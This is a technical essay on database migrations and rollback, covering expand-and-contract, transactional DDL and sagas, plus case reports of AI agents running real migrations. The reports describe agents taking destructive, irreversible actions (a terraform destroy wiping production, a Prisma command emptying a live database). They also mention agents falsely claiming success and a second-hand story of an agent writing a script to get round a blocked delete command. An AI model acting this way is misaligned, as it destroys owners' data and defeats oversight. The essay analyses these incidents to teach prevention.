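| Gabriel José / García Márquez | Gabriel / José García Márquez | Gabriel José García / Márquez |

If 5% of the million customers have names of three or more words, the rule's split is a guess for 50,000 people. If 70% of those guesses are right, 15,000 people end up with the wrong first and last names. At 1,000 rows a second, the migration would also take about 17 minutes, and the old code could not work properly until it finished. Hodgson warns that a team rolling back under pressure needs a reverse migration that it has already tested.

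A backup made just before the release has every old name in the right columns. But if the engineers replace the live database with it, they lose all 6,000 registrations and every ticket sold in those three hours. Point-in-time recovery doesn't help, because the old columns last existed before the first of those 6,000 customers registered.

The least harmful way to roll back combines the last two remedies. The engineers restore the backup to a separate database, create the old columns in the live one, and copy the million names across by customer number. They then split only the names of the 6,000 new customers and of any existing customers who changed their name during the three hours. At the same 5% rate, they have to guess how to split about 300 of the new customers' names, instead of 50,000 names overall. Rolling back a seat map fault this way takes a lot of work during an outage.

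### Two conditions for going back

The remedies fail for different reasons, and each reason corresponds to a condition that engineers can check before a release:

- **Restoring code.** Old code is safe to restore only if it accepts every state that the new code may have written.
- **Reversing a change to data.** Engineers can reverse a transformation from its output alone only if no two inputs give the same output.

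The agency's old code fails the condition for restoring code because it cannot read a table without `first_name`. Other failures are harder to see. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* reports that the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change of protocol, meaning the form in which programs store data or send it to each other. In one of its examples, a new version compresses data before saving it. The old version doesn't decompress data, so it can't read anything the new version saved.

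In another of AWS's examples, a release changes a single number. Two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and either one closes the connection if it receives nothing for longer than that. The new version sends the signal every ten seconds, so servers running the old version drop their connections to servers running the new one. This happens during the release as well as during a rollback, because most teams replace their servers a few at a time and both versions run together for a while. The ticket agency would have had the same problem, because every server still running the old code would have started to fail as soon as the migration dropped the columns.

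The old code "accepts" a state only if it also leaves that state intact. Suppose a new version adds a preferred language to each customer's record. If the old version reads a record, changes the address and writes back only the fields it knows about, it erases the language without raising an error. AWS usually designs its programs to keep fields they don't recognize, so an older version can run safely beside a newer one.

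Before a release, "may have written" is the right test because nobody knows what the new code will write. Afterwards, engineers can query the stored data. If a new version can mark an order as "partly refunded" but a query finds no such orders, the old code may still be safe to restore, provided the team first stops the new version from creating any. Besides accepting the stored data, the old code must handle the inputs arriving now, as Knight Capital found.

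A change to data can be reversed only if different inputs always produce different outputs. The merge turns both "Mary Ann / Evans" and "Mary / Ann Evans" into "Mary Ann Evans". A reverse function would have to return both originals for the same value, which no function can do, even with a list of compound surnames. Renaming a column is reversible because each value stays the same. Rounding prices to the nearest dollar is irreversible because $4.60 and $5.20 both become $5. The shop's phone-number bug failed this condition too.

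A merge that can't be reversed from its output alone can be reversible with a little extra information. The agency could have stored the length of each first name in an extra column. A program could then use the number 8 to split "Mary Ann Evans" after "Mary Ann". Keeping the old columns for a while is a simpler way to make the merge reversible.

Neither method would help with the 6,000 new customers. Each of them typed a full name into one box, so the agency has no record of where the first name ends. A reverse migration therefore has to handle both the rows the migration changed and the rows the new code created afterwards.

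### What a transaction can undo, and until when

Databases have their own `ROLLBACK` command, which can give engineers too much confidence. It can cancel a transaction only before the transaction commits.

Suppose the agency runs its whole migration as one transaction in PostgreSQL. The script adds `full_name`, fills it in, drops the old columns, and then counts the customers whose `full_name` is blank. The count should be zero, but it is 3,000 because those customers have no last name on record, and joining text to a missing value with SQL's usual operator gives a missing value. The script issues `ROLLBACK`, which removes `full_name` and restores both old columns with every name intact. No customer saw the blank names, because other users can't see a transaction's changes until it commits.

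Now suppose the count is zero and the script commits. Three hours later, `ROLLBACK` does nothing because the transaction is over. Committing guarantees that the changes will last, and other programs have relied on them since. Even if a database could cancel an old transaction, it would have to put the 6,000 new customers into a table with no `full_name` column, and it has no first and last names for them. According to PostgreSQL's *Modifying Tables*, the data in a dropped column disappears with it. PostgreSQL may leave the old bytes on disk for some time, but ordinary queries can't reach them.

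Holding the transaction open for three hours, until the release was shown to work, would not work either. PostgreSQL locks a table while it changes the columns and keeps the lock until the transaction ends, so no customer could log in. The new code also could not read `full_name`, because it uses a separate database connection. A transaction protects against faults that a script can detect before anyone uses the result, but the seat map crashed only when customers used it.

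PostgreSQL could restore the dropped columns before the commit because, unlike MySQL, it lets a transaction include schema changes, which are written in the part of SQL called data definition language (DDL). The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* lists only two exceptions, which are adding or dropping a database and adding or dropping a tablespace (a storage location on disk). Yugabyte, which makes a PostgreSQL-compatible database, gives an example in *Transactional DDL*. A user starts with a one-row table, then adds a row, a column and another row inside a transaction. `ROLLBACK` removes the new column and both new rows, leaving only the original row.

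MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back*, part of the manual for version 9.7, advises against putting schema changes in a transaction at all. An `ALTER TABLE` command first commits whatever transaction is open, and then MySQL commits again once the command has run. With MySQL's default settings, the agency's script would therefore go like this:

1. The script starts a transaction.
2. It adds `full_name`. MySQL commits, and the transaction ends.
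3. It fills in the names. MySQL commits this too, because no transaction is open any more.
4. It drops the old columns, and MySQL commits again.
5. It counts 3,000 blank names and issues `ROLLBACK`, which has nothing left to undo.

The 3,000 names now exist only in a backup.

| | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|
| `ALTER TABLE` inside a transaction | Becomes part of the transaction | Ends the transaction by committing it |
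| `ROLLBACK` after dropping a column | The column and its data return | The column stays dropped |
| Server crashes during one `ALTER TABLE` | The change is completely absent | The change is either complete or absent |
| `ROLLBACK` after the commit | No effect | No effect |

The third row describes atomic DDL, which applies to tables in MySQL's standard storage engine, InnoDB. MySQL's *Atomic DDL* distinguishes this from transactional DDL because it protects each command separately. If the server crashes between steps 3 and 4, MySQL keeps the results of the first three steps. On MySQL, a team has to run the count before the drop, as a separate step that can stop the script. That order is also worth using on PostgreSQL, because an engineer or an agent may later copy the script to a different database.

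### The same change by expand and contract

The agency could have made the same change and still been able to return to the old code for most of the process. The method is called expand and contract, or parallel change. The team first expands the database to support both the old form and the new, then moves the programs over, and removes the old form only when nothing uses it. Agile Data credits Pramod Sadalage and Peter Schuh with promoting a period of parallel schemas in 2002, and Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* traces the name parallel change to a talk that Joshua Kerievsky gave in 2010.

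The agency would need four versions of its program:

- Version 1 is the original. It reads and writes the two old columns.
- Version 2 reads the old columns but writes to all three.
- Version 3 reads `full_name` and still writes to all three.
- Version 4 reads and writes only `full_name`.

The change then takes seven steps.

1. **Add the new column.** The engineers add `full_name` and allow it to be blank. Version 1 carries on without using it. If the column required a value, the database would reject every customer that version 1 tried to register.
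2. **Write to both.** The engineers deploy version 2. The form still has two boxes, and the program saves the two names as before, along with the joined name.
3. **Copy the old rows.** A script fills in `full_name` for existing customers. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026), which works through a similar change, recommends doing this in batches, because one huge update can hold locks and put pressure on the server. Its sample code uses batches of 1,000 rows.
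4. **Compare.** A query counts the customers whose `full_name` doesn't match their two old names. The team fixes any mismatches and keeps running the query for some days.
5. **Switch reads.** The engineers deploy version 3, ideally to a small share of traffic first.
6. **Stop the old writes.** The engineers make sure the old columns can be blank and deploy version 4, whose form has a single name box.
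7. **Drop the old columns.** This should wait until nothing has used them for a while.

| Step | Version running | Is code rollback safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new column | 1 | Yes, since the code hasn't changed |
| 2. Write to both | 2 | Yes, to version 1 |
| 3. Copy the old rows | 2 | Yes, to version 1, but the team must copy again before moving on |
| 4. Compare | 2 | Yes, on the same terms |
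| 5. Switch reads | 3 | Yes, to version 2, and from there to version 1 |
| **6. Stop the old writes (point of no return)** | 4 | To version 3, but no further |
| 7. Drop the old columns | 4 | Only to an earlier build of version 4 |

Suppose version 3 introduces the seat-map fault. It still uses the two-box form and writes to all three columns, so three hours later all three contain the names of the 6,000 new customers. The engineers redeploy version 2 in a couple of minutes. They don't need a reverse migration or a backup, and every customer keeps the right name.

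The change becomes irreversible when the first customer registers through version 4's single box. That customer has no `first_name`, so versions 1 and 2 can no longer handle every row in the table. Microsoft places the irreversible step later, when the old columns are dropped. Both descriptions are reasonable. Between steps 6 and 7, the million older names are still in their columns, so a team returning to version 1 would need to split only the names entered or changed since step 6. After the drop, it would need to split them all or find a backup.

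Microsoft's example goes in the opposite direction, splitting one `Name` column into first and last names. The script has to guess in step 3, when it splits the existing names, and Microsoft warns that suffixes, compound surnames and single-word names make this hard. The agency's data is easier to copy, but going back after step 6 is hard. Before starting, a team should work out which direction loses information, because that direction will need the most checking.

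### Why the order matters

The team can safely roll back only one version at a time. If the team went straight from version 3 to version 1, both versions would be running for a few minutes during the changeover. A customer might register on a version 1 server, which leaves `full_name` blank, and then load a page from a version 3 server, which would find no name. Going through version 2 avoids this because version 2 reads the old columns and still fills in the new one.

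AWS follows a similar rule for stored files, but it changes reading before writing. In its example, a service has to switch from saving data as XML to saving it as JSON, two common text formats. In the "Prepare" phase, every server gets code that can read JSON but still writes XML. In the "Activate" phase, the servers start writing JSON. AWS needs this order because each file exists in only one format, so a server that couldn't read JSON would fail on the first new file. The agency can change writing first because its table holds both forms of each name, and programs can keep reading the old form until the new one is complete.

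AWS can undo either phase but not both, because software from before the Prepare phase can't read the JSON that servers wrote during the Activate phase. AWS therefore waits between the phases, usually for a few days, until it is confident that it won't need the oldest version again. For the agency, the most important place to wait is before step 6.

Each step also assumes that the previous one reached every server. If one server still runs version 1 when the team reaches step 5, it will keep registering customers without a `full_name`. Knight's losses followed an update that missed its eighth server. AWS points out that many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, which is not enough here. When AWS changed how the servers behind its DynamoDB database communicated, an engineer checked that each phase had succeeded on every server before starting the next.

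AWS tests all this before a release, in a process it calls upgrade-downgrade testing. Engineers deploy the new version to about half of the servers in a test environment, then to the rest, and then roll back in the same stages, with simulated traffic running throughout. The agency's original release would have failed at the halfway stage, as soon as a server with the old code tried to read `first_name`. The test is useful only if the environment resembles production. AWS describes one case in which each test service had a single server, and another in which a team updated all its test servers at once to save time. In both cases, the old and new versions never ran together, and the tests missed a problem that appeared in production.

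### What it costs

Expand and contract replaces one afternoon's release with three deployments, two schema changes and a long data copy. If the agency waits three days after each deployment, the work takes at least nine days, and it may be sensible to keep the old columns for some weeks after that. Somebody has to keep track of the work throughout. *Canary Release* (2014) recommends parallel change for database changes during a gradual release, and also recommends running as few versions in production as possible, because the team has to manage them all.

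Writing everything twice adds little load when both copies are in the same row, as they are here. But if the copies are in different databases, an ordinary transaction can't cover both, so one write can succeed while the other fails.

The two copies can then drift apart, and there are several ways for this to happen even within one table:

- Support staff may have a script that changes `last_name` directly. If it corrects 50 names a day, 500 customers have mismatched names after ten days.
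- The program may contain a mistake. Microsoft's sample code for writing to both forms builds the combined name before it stores the new first and last names. Run exactly as printed, it would save the customer's previous name in the combined column.
- The team may roll back to version 1 for a day. Any customer who changes their name that day gets new values in the old columns and keeps an outdated `full_name`. A copying script that fills in only the blank rows, as Microsoft's does, would not correct it.

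The comparison in step 4 would find all of these. *Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe* (2015) describes how an engineer moved merchant records between tables at Stripe, the payment company. Stripe wrote to both sets of tables and compared them for days, treating the old tables as correct, before it copied the older records. That order seems wise for important data, because the team finds mistakes in its new code while they affect only a few recent rows.

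A trigger, a rule inside the database that runs whenever a row changes, can keep the copies in sync even when other programs write to the table. Microsoft generally prefers to do this in application code, which is easier to see and to remove later, but accepts triggers when a team can't update every program at once.

Programs that only read the old columns cause trouble later, at steps 6 and 7. A weekly sales report might still use `last_name`, and nobody would notice until it came out with blanks. Microsoft suggests looking for these programs in the database's record of recent queries. It warns against blocking access to the column to see what breaks, because that causes an outage. Some newer tools automate part of this checking. In *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?*, Madden (2026) explains that his company's database tool can run checks before and after each operation in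 a migration. A check before step 7 could confirm that no customer has a blank `full_name`, but it could not find a report that someone runs from a spreadsheet.

The team may also never drop the old columns, because doing so brings no visible benefit once version 4 works. The columns then hold correct names for old customers and blanks for new ones, and an engineer or agent who finds `first_name` two years later might reasonably use it. Knight's losses came from Power Peg code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

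These precautions may not be worthwhile for a small internal tool. If only 40 people use it, the team can take it offline for ten minutes, copy the table, make the change and test it before anyone returns. If the test fails, restoring the copy loses no data, because nobody has entered any since the copy was made.

### When to roll forward instead

At the ticket agency, the original release has already dropped the columns, so rolling forward is probably the best choice. The names are fine, and the new code works with them. If the seat map has its own setting, the engineers can switch it off and let customers choose seats from a list until they deploy a corrected version. Rolling forward keeps all 6,000 registrations and avoids having to guess how to split names.

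If the engineers can't find the fault quickly, they can copy the previous version's seat-map code into the current program. This is still rolling forward, because the result is a new version that works with `full_name`. It restores the seat map's old behavior without changing the data.

To roll forward, somebody has to understand the fault before fixing it, whereas a rollback needs no diagnosis. The fix is also new code written in a hurry, so it may contain another fault. If the old code passes the condition for restoring it, rolling back first and investigating afterwards is usually better. Customers get a working site in minutes, and the engineers have time to test their repair.

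AWS's release guidance recommends that engineers deciding whether to roll back compare the current release with the one they might return to, including the source code and the versions of outside libraries. If a problem seems specific to one environment, AWS suggests leaving the others alone and waiting for a new release with the fix. If it could affect other environments, AWS suggests considering a rollback there too, even before customers notice a problem. At the agency, engineers would have seen the dropped columns in this comparison, and rolling back several environments would have spread the login failure to each of them.

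Making that comparison before the release is safer than making it during an outage. With each release, a team could record the oldest version that is still safe to restore, and have its deployment system refuse to restore anything older. In the seven-step plan, the recorded version would change from 1 to 3 at step 6, and from 3 to 4 at step 7. The record has to change before the step begins, because the first customer could register through the new form a second later. This record would be especially useful where an agent or an automatic rule can start a rollback, since either might do so without checking the database.

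## Three migrations run by AI agents

The ticket agency's migration was a made-up example, but AI agents ran at least three real migrations in 2026. In February, an agent deleted a course platform's servers and database. In July, another agent emptied a website's database. In November, a group of agents moved a live system from one database program to another.

All three stories come largely from the people involved. The first is based on the owner's newsletter and a later interview. The second comes from one Reddit user's post, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) shows. A co-founder of the company behind the third wrote its account with the agents, on a site that promotes them. These accounts help explain how such migrations fail or succeed, but they can't show how often.

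| | DataTalks.Club | The Prisma case | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could reach | All of production, through the owner's cloud account | The live database, with permission to change it | Restored copies first, then production |
| What had been rehearsed | Nothing | Nothing, as far as the reports show | The copying, and 1,450 database statements |
| What could be restored | Everything, from a snapshot the owner couldn't see | Most of it, from backups and other sources | The old data as it stood at the switch, if the team kept it |
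| Where a stop was possible | When Terraform listed its planned changes | Before the command ran | When the agents asked a question or waited for a person's "go" |

### DataTalks.Club and Terraform's state

Terraform is a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources. An engineer writes files that describe which resources should exist, and Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of the real resources it manages. The command `terraform plan` compares the files with the state and lists the changes needed. `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state. If the state is empty, Terraform treats every resource in the files as not yet created, even if a company's systems are already running in the same cloud account.

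Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses on data and machine learning. On the evening of February 26 he was using Claude Code to move another of his websites to AWS. According to Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the evening went like this:

1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he told the agent to add the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep them separate.
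2. He was on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore began to build a second copy of everything. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop as an archive, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the production one. Grigorev didn't notice.
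5. The agent said that deleting the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler", and ran `terraform destroy`. The platform's database, servers and network disappeared.

The effect of that last command depended entirely on which state file was in the folder:

| Moment | What the state listed | What `terraform destroy` would have deleted |
|---|---|---|
| On the new laptop, before anything ran | Nothing | Nothing |
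| After the interrupted `apply` | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | Production | Production |

The deletion happened because the production state was restored at the wrong moment. The setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) gave as the root cause, explains the duplicates but not the deletion.

Neither a second person nor a classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode could have told the safe command from the disastrous one by its text. Permission prompts might not have helped either. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he had switched them off but had still seen the agent's proposal and agreed with it, thinking it covered only the duplicates.

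A list of what was about to be deleted would have been more useful. Terraform normally prints one before a `destroy` and asks for confirmation, but it skips the question when automatic approval is on, as it was here. An hour earlier, Grigorev had caught the first mistake because a list looked too long. He would probably have stopped again if he had seen the course database on a list.

### How the course data came back

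The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed it up every night at 2:00 a.m. But AWS had deleted the automated backups along with the database. Its event log still listed that night's backup, but the link to it didn't work.

Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that promised a reply within an hour, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in 40 minutes, confirmed that the snapshots were gone from his account, and then found one on AWS's side that he couldn't see. AWS made it available about 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows. As at PocketOS, the data survived in a copy that the customer hadn't known about and couldn't restore without help. He thought he could have rebuilt something for the course then in progress, but the older courses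 would have been lost.

He then changed several things at once:

- **The agent no longer runs Terraform.** It can prepare a plan, which he reads, and he runs the commands himself. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, wrote that none of Grigorev's measures changed how he used the agent, but his own post lists this one.
- **Deletion protection** is on in both Terraform and AWS. He concedes that somebody with the right access can still switch it off from the command line.
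- **Independent backups** go to separate storage, outside Terraform's control.
- **A nightly restore test** builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It keeps the result as a spare and deletes the previous day's.
- **The state file** is now in shared online storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop.

Most teams lack a restore test. A row count shows that the backup opens, but it would not detect 900 shortened phone numbers. The test program also has to delete a database every night, so its credential should not work on the live database.

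Moving the state file prevents a repeat of step 2, because every machine now has access to the record of what exists. It doesn't make `terraform destroy` safer, and arguably makes it more dangerous, because the production state is now always accessible. The other changes protect against that, as does splitting the two sites into separate Terraform projects, which Grigorev had done by the time of the interview. He kept both in one AWS account because he works alone and didn't want the extra overhead. He said that with a team he would use separate accounts for development and production.

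### Why a comparison emptied a live database

Prisma is a tool for querying a database and changing its schema. It stores each schema change as a migration file and keeps these files in order in a project folder.

The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website in late July and let it run commands and repair the schema. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the "shadow database". The site's data was gone within about ten minutes of the start of the session.

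`migrate diff` compares two versions of a schema and reports the differences, which sounds harmless. The trouble is that a folder of migration files doesn't describe a finished schema. It is a list of steps, such as "create a table of tools", "add a rating" and "rename the rating to score". To find out what the steps add up to, Prisma carries them out on a disposable database, the shadow database, and looks at the result. Prisma's documentation confirms that `migrate diff` needs a shadow database whenever one side of the comparison is a migrations folder. The process has four steps:

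1. Empty the shadow database.
2. Run every migration file on it, from oldest to newest.
3. Read the resulting schema.
4. Compare it with the other version and report the differences.

Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. A leftover table would spoil the comparison, so Prisma removes them all. The command therefore removed all 22 tables, including any unrelated to the agent's repair.

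Replaying the migration files then restored tables but no rows, because migration files mostly record structure. Nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and all the users, reviews and likes were gone. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, were not recreated at all because the migrations folder was out of date and had no step that created them. This can happen when someone uses `prisma db push`, which changes the database directly without writing a migration file.

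The developer recovered part of the data from backups, found more in other places, and had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. The agent announced that it had to stop and check for damage, then reported that it had destroyed the database, whereas many of the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied claimed success. Because the database was already gone, the honest report could only help recovery start sooner.

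### Was it the agent's mistake or the tool's?

Madden, who works for Prisma, argues that cases like this are failures of tools more than of agents. He is promoting a new version of Prisma, but users of the hosting provider Railway have reported the same accident, and some describe it as their own mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reports running the command personally and losing every table in a database that had been through 66 migrations. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) reports losing a whole database this way in May, two months before the Opus 5 case.

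The damage differed each time. *Production PostgreSQL data wiped* (yousefnijim) describes a database in which all 37 tables were still there with the right structure. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (bushmasterhtps), only Prisma's own record of migrations was left. A quick check can easily miss the first kind of damage because the list of tables looks normal, so anyone checking for it should also count rows.

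The mistake is easy to make with hosted databases. Prisma can usually create a shadow database and delete it afterwards, but many hosted databases don't allow that, so the user has to set one up and supply its address. A person or agent with only one address at hand may supply that one. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for both databases and notes that its production commands, such as `prisma migrate deploy`, never use a shadow database.

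Simple safeguards could have prevented this. If the agent's credential had allowed it only to read the live database, Prisma's attempt to empty it would have failed with an error. A spare database on the developer's laptop would have given the agent a correct address to use. The tool could also refuse to empty a database that contains rows unless somebody has marked it as disposable.

Prisma already had a milder safeguard. Versions 6.15 and later refuse to run the most destructive commands when they detect an agent, unless a person consents. If the developer was using one of those versions, the check evidently didn't cover `migrate diff`.

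Prisma 8 drops the shadow database. It stores a full description of the schema with each version and works out a migration by comparing two descriptions, without connecting to any database. It also marks each database with its schema version and does not run a migration that starts from a different version. That should prevent an agent from applying a staging migration to production by mistake, provided the two databases are at different versions.

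Madden admits that no tool can stop an agent with the production password from opening its own connection and running any command it chooses. Grigorev makes the same point with a story he saw on Twitter, in which someone blocked a file-deletion command and the agent wrote a short Python program to delete the files instead. The story is second-hand, but it is another reason to keep the password from the agent.

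### Agent Swarm's rehearsals

desplega.sh's *agent-swarm* is open-source software in which a lead agent divides a goal into tasks and gives them to other agents, such as Claude Code, that each work in an isolated container. The company also uses it, and in November 2026 its own installation outgrew its database. Agent Swarm's *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (2026) is a log of the move.

SQLite keeps a database in one file, which the application opens directly, while PostgreSQL runs as a separate server that many programs can share. Agent Swarm's SQLite file had reached 87 GB, and one slow statement could stall the entire service.

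On November 20, co-founder Taras Yarema and a user named Dani agreed that the software would keep supporting both databases, with one setting to choose between them, and that every end-to-end test had to pass on both. Yarema's instructions to the agents contained 18 decisions and a set of conditions for stopping. The agents wrote the PostgreSQL version over a weekend, pausing once to ask a question, and it was in the main code by Monday.

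To try the move on real data, an agent then restored a copy of production and rehearsed on it. The rehearsals and checks of the next two days covered three kinds of problem:

- **Rows that won't fit.** By default, SQLite lets a program store text in a column meant for numbers, and PostgreSQL does not. The copying tool learned to name every row that PostgreSQL refused, so that someone could repair it.
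- **Statements that behave differently.** The agents replayed 1,450 database statements. This is worth doing even for statements that run without errors. With default settings, for example, a `LIKE` search for "paris" finds "Paris" in SQLite but not in PostgreSQL.
- **Delays.** A simulation found a hang of 15 minutes, which would have been an outage if it had first appeared in production.

In a later rehearsal, the team copied the data into the server that production would use. The team copied 24 million rows three times in all, apparently twice for practice and once for the move itself.

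A person gave the "go" on November 25. The system stopped, the final copy passed its checks, and production switched to PostgreSQL at 1:44 a.m. on November 26. The first error came at 1:46. The log for that night includes an "out of shared memory" error, which PostgreSQL usually gives when transactions hold more locks than it has room to track, and a script the agents had missed during conversion. It also includes two gates that "fail open", meaning they let work through when the check itself breaks, where a fail-stop gate would have blocked it.

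A rehearsal without live traffic can easily miss a problem with locks, and no rehearsal can test a script that nobody has listed. Human engineers have the same difficulty. *Taskcluster's DB (Part 3)* (2020) describes a migration that took six hours on a copy of production but ran much slower live, partly because the engineers had left other operations running. They had to give up near the end of the planned downtime.

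They had prepared for that. The database was seven versions ahead of the code they returned to, but it contained functions that translated between the two, so the old code ran without trouble. Later they moved the same table while the service stayed up. New rows went into a new table, programs read from both, and a background job took a few days to move the old rows. The job moved only tasks whose deadlines had passed, because nothing could change those while it was copying them.

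### Whether the old database was still a fallback

The cutover is the moment when live traffic moves from an old system to a new one. Until then, going back is easy because the old system is still in use. At 1:44 a.m., Agent Swarm's old SQLite file was presumably complete, since the system had stopped for the final copy. The software still supported SQLite, so switching back would have meant changing one setting.

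After the first new write, PostgreSQL contained data that the SQLite file lacked. The file could have remained a full fallback only if a program copied each new write back to it, and it isn't established whether Agent Swarm did this or how long it kept the file. Without such copying, going back to SQLite loses every write made since the switch. A shop that takes 60 orders an hour and switches at 1:44 would lose about two orders by going back at 1:46 and about 376 by going back at 8:00.

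At 1:46, rolling back might still have been easy. By the time Yarema woke up, it would probably have been hard, and the agents were already rolling forward by fixing faults on PostgreSQL. That may well have been the right decision for a few errors. But it is better to decide before the cutover, by writing down which errors would justify rolling back, until what time, and who makes the decision. This matters more for an agent working through the night than for a person, because the agent may keep repairing one error after another until it is too late to roll back.

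Engineers who ran other large migrations made rollback a requirement. In *How World War Heroes merged 100m+ player accounts and reshaped matchmaking*, Orlov describes combining two sets of game servers with at most two hours of downtime. His team insisted that rollback stay possible at release and that testers be able to try the merged result on real production data first. The team rejected moving each player's data at login, partly because that left no clean way to roll back.

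Another way to reduce the risk is to move less data. Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies, needed to upgrade a 56 TB database. *Upgrading a 56TB database that's growing at 250GB per day* (Sutton, 2026) explains that the company sent new jobs to a new database, moved 1.23 TB of essential records there, and left the old jobs where they were. The first cutover failed, and the team tried again the same evening. When the old database later restarted for its upgrade, only requests about old jobs were affected, for about 90 seconds.

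## Effects outside the system that cannot be undone

The agents in those migrations changed data that their owners controlled, so a good enough copy could restore it. A copy cannot reverse an external side effect, which is a result outside the system's own storage, such as a sent email or a settled payment. Engineers can usually at most compensate for it by taking a new action that offsets the earlier one.

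### One release with four effects

Suppose a small company makes a barcode library, which other developers install from a public package registry (a site that stores published software). A bookshop chain has agreed to pay $400 once the library can read a new type of label. The company asks an agent to release the new version, and the agent completes four steps:

1. It adds an invoice to the company's database.
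2. It charges the chain's card $400.
3. It publishes version 3.2.0 to the registry.
4. It emails the chain to say that the new label works.

An hour later, an engineer discovers that the agent published an unfinished branch. The new label doesn't work, and the package includes a file with the password to the company's test server. Developers have already downloaded the package 240 times.

| Effect | What the company can erase | What it can only offset | What remains with other people |
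|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The database row | An invoice already in the accounts, with a credit note | Reports and other systems that copied the row |
| Card charge | A payment the company hasn't collected yet | A completed charge, with a refund | The bank's record, and any overdraft fee the charge caused |
| Email | A message still waiting to go out | A delivered message, with a correction | The chain's copy, and any copies it forwarded |
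| Package | The registry's copy, if the registry allows it | The faulty code, with a new version | The 240 downloads |

A card charge has two stages, and engineers can use the time between them. The bank first authorizes the payment by setting the money aside, and the company later captures (collects) it. Until the capture, the company can cancel the authorization and the customer pays nothing. After that, the company has to make a refund, which is a second payment and may take days to arrive.

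Some registries let publishers remove a version only within a limited time or only if no other package depends on it, and no registry can delete the copies on other people's machines. The company can make the leaked password useless by changing it, without anyone else's cooperation. But to fix the faulty code, it needs each developer to install a newer version, and some never will.

### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a general method for compensation in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. They were concerned with long database transactions, which can hold locks for hours and keep other users waiting. A saga splits the long task into shorter transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and each one commits as soon as it finishes. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction for each step, so that *C*₁ offsets *T*₁, and so on. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

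- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ if every step succeeds
- *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁ if the task fails after step *j*

Suppose the barcode release is a saga, and the registry rejects the package because version 3.2.0 already exists. The agent has already added the invoice and charged the card, so the saga refunds the $400 and then deletes the invoice. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, the refund program may need to read the payment's number from the invoice, which it couldn't do if the invoice were already gone.

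Unlike a transaction, a saga exposes its partial results while it runs. The chain could see a $400 charge before there was anything to install, so it is better to authorize the card first, then publish the package, capture the money and send the email last. If publication fails, the company only has to cancel the authorization.

A saga also starts compensating only when a step fails. Every step of the faulty release succeeded, so a person has to start the compensation an hour later. Compensating in strict reverse order would be a poor choice, because more developers download the package every minute. The engineers should change the password and withdraw the package before they write to the chain.

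### When a compensation fails or comes too late

A compensation can fail like any other action. If the payment provider doesn't respond, the program can try the refund again later, as long as retrying can't refund the money twice. If the chain has closed its card account, retrying won't help and somebody has to arrange a bank transfer. Until the money is refunded, the invoice should stay in the database, marked "refund owed", because deleting it would also delete the record of the debt. The program should still withdraw the package in the meantime, since that doesn't depend on the refund.

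An effect is harder to repair once someone has acted on it. Suppose the chain reads the email and pays a technician $600 to install the library in its shops. Sending a correction doesn't return the $600. Another developer may have built version 3.2.0 into a product that stops working if the registry removes that version. Once the company has changed the password, leaving the version available with a warning might do less harm than withdrawing it. Knight Capital had the same problem with its executed trades.

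### Previews, delays and approvals

A preview would have been the easiest way to catch the faulty release. Packaging tools can usually list the files they are about to upload, and a password file would stand out in a list of 30. A preview of the charge should show the amount and the customer, and a preview of the email should show the final text and every recipient.

A delay gives the company more time to undo an effect. The company could hold each email for ten minutes and publish each package to a private registry first. As with soft delete, the delay helps only if a person or program checks the result in time. An automatic test could install the private copy and try to read one of the new labels. If the test failed, the company could delete the private package and the waiting email, and cancel the card authorization, without anyone outside having to do anything.

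The public release most needs a person's approval because it is the hardest step to undo. The approver should see the list of files rather than the agent's summary, and the approval should cover only that exact package. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six options besides approving and refusing: pausing the agent, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it and rolling it back. Deferring suits the email, which can wait until the package has passed its test. Tallam has measured the core of this design but has not yet tested the whole system on a live agent benchmark.

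### Outboxes and idempotency keys

A database transaction can't include sending an email. If a program sends the email first and the transaction then fails, the customer gets an email about an invoice that doesn't exist. If the program commits first and crashes before sending the email, the customer never gets it.

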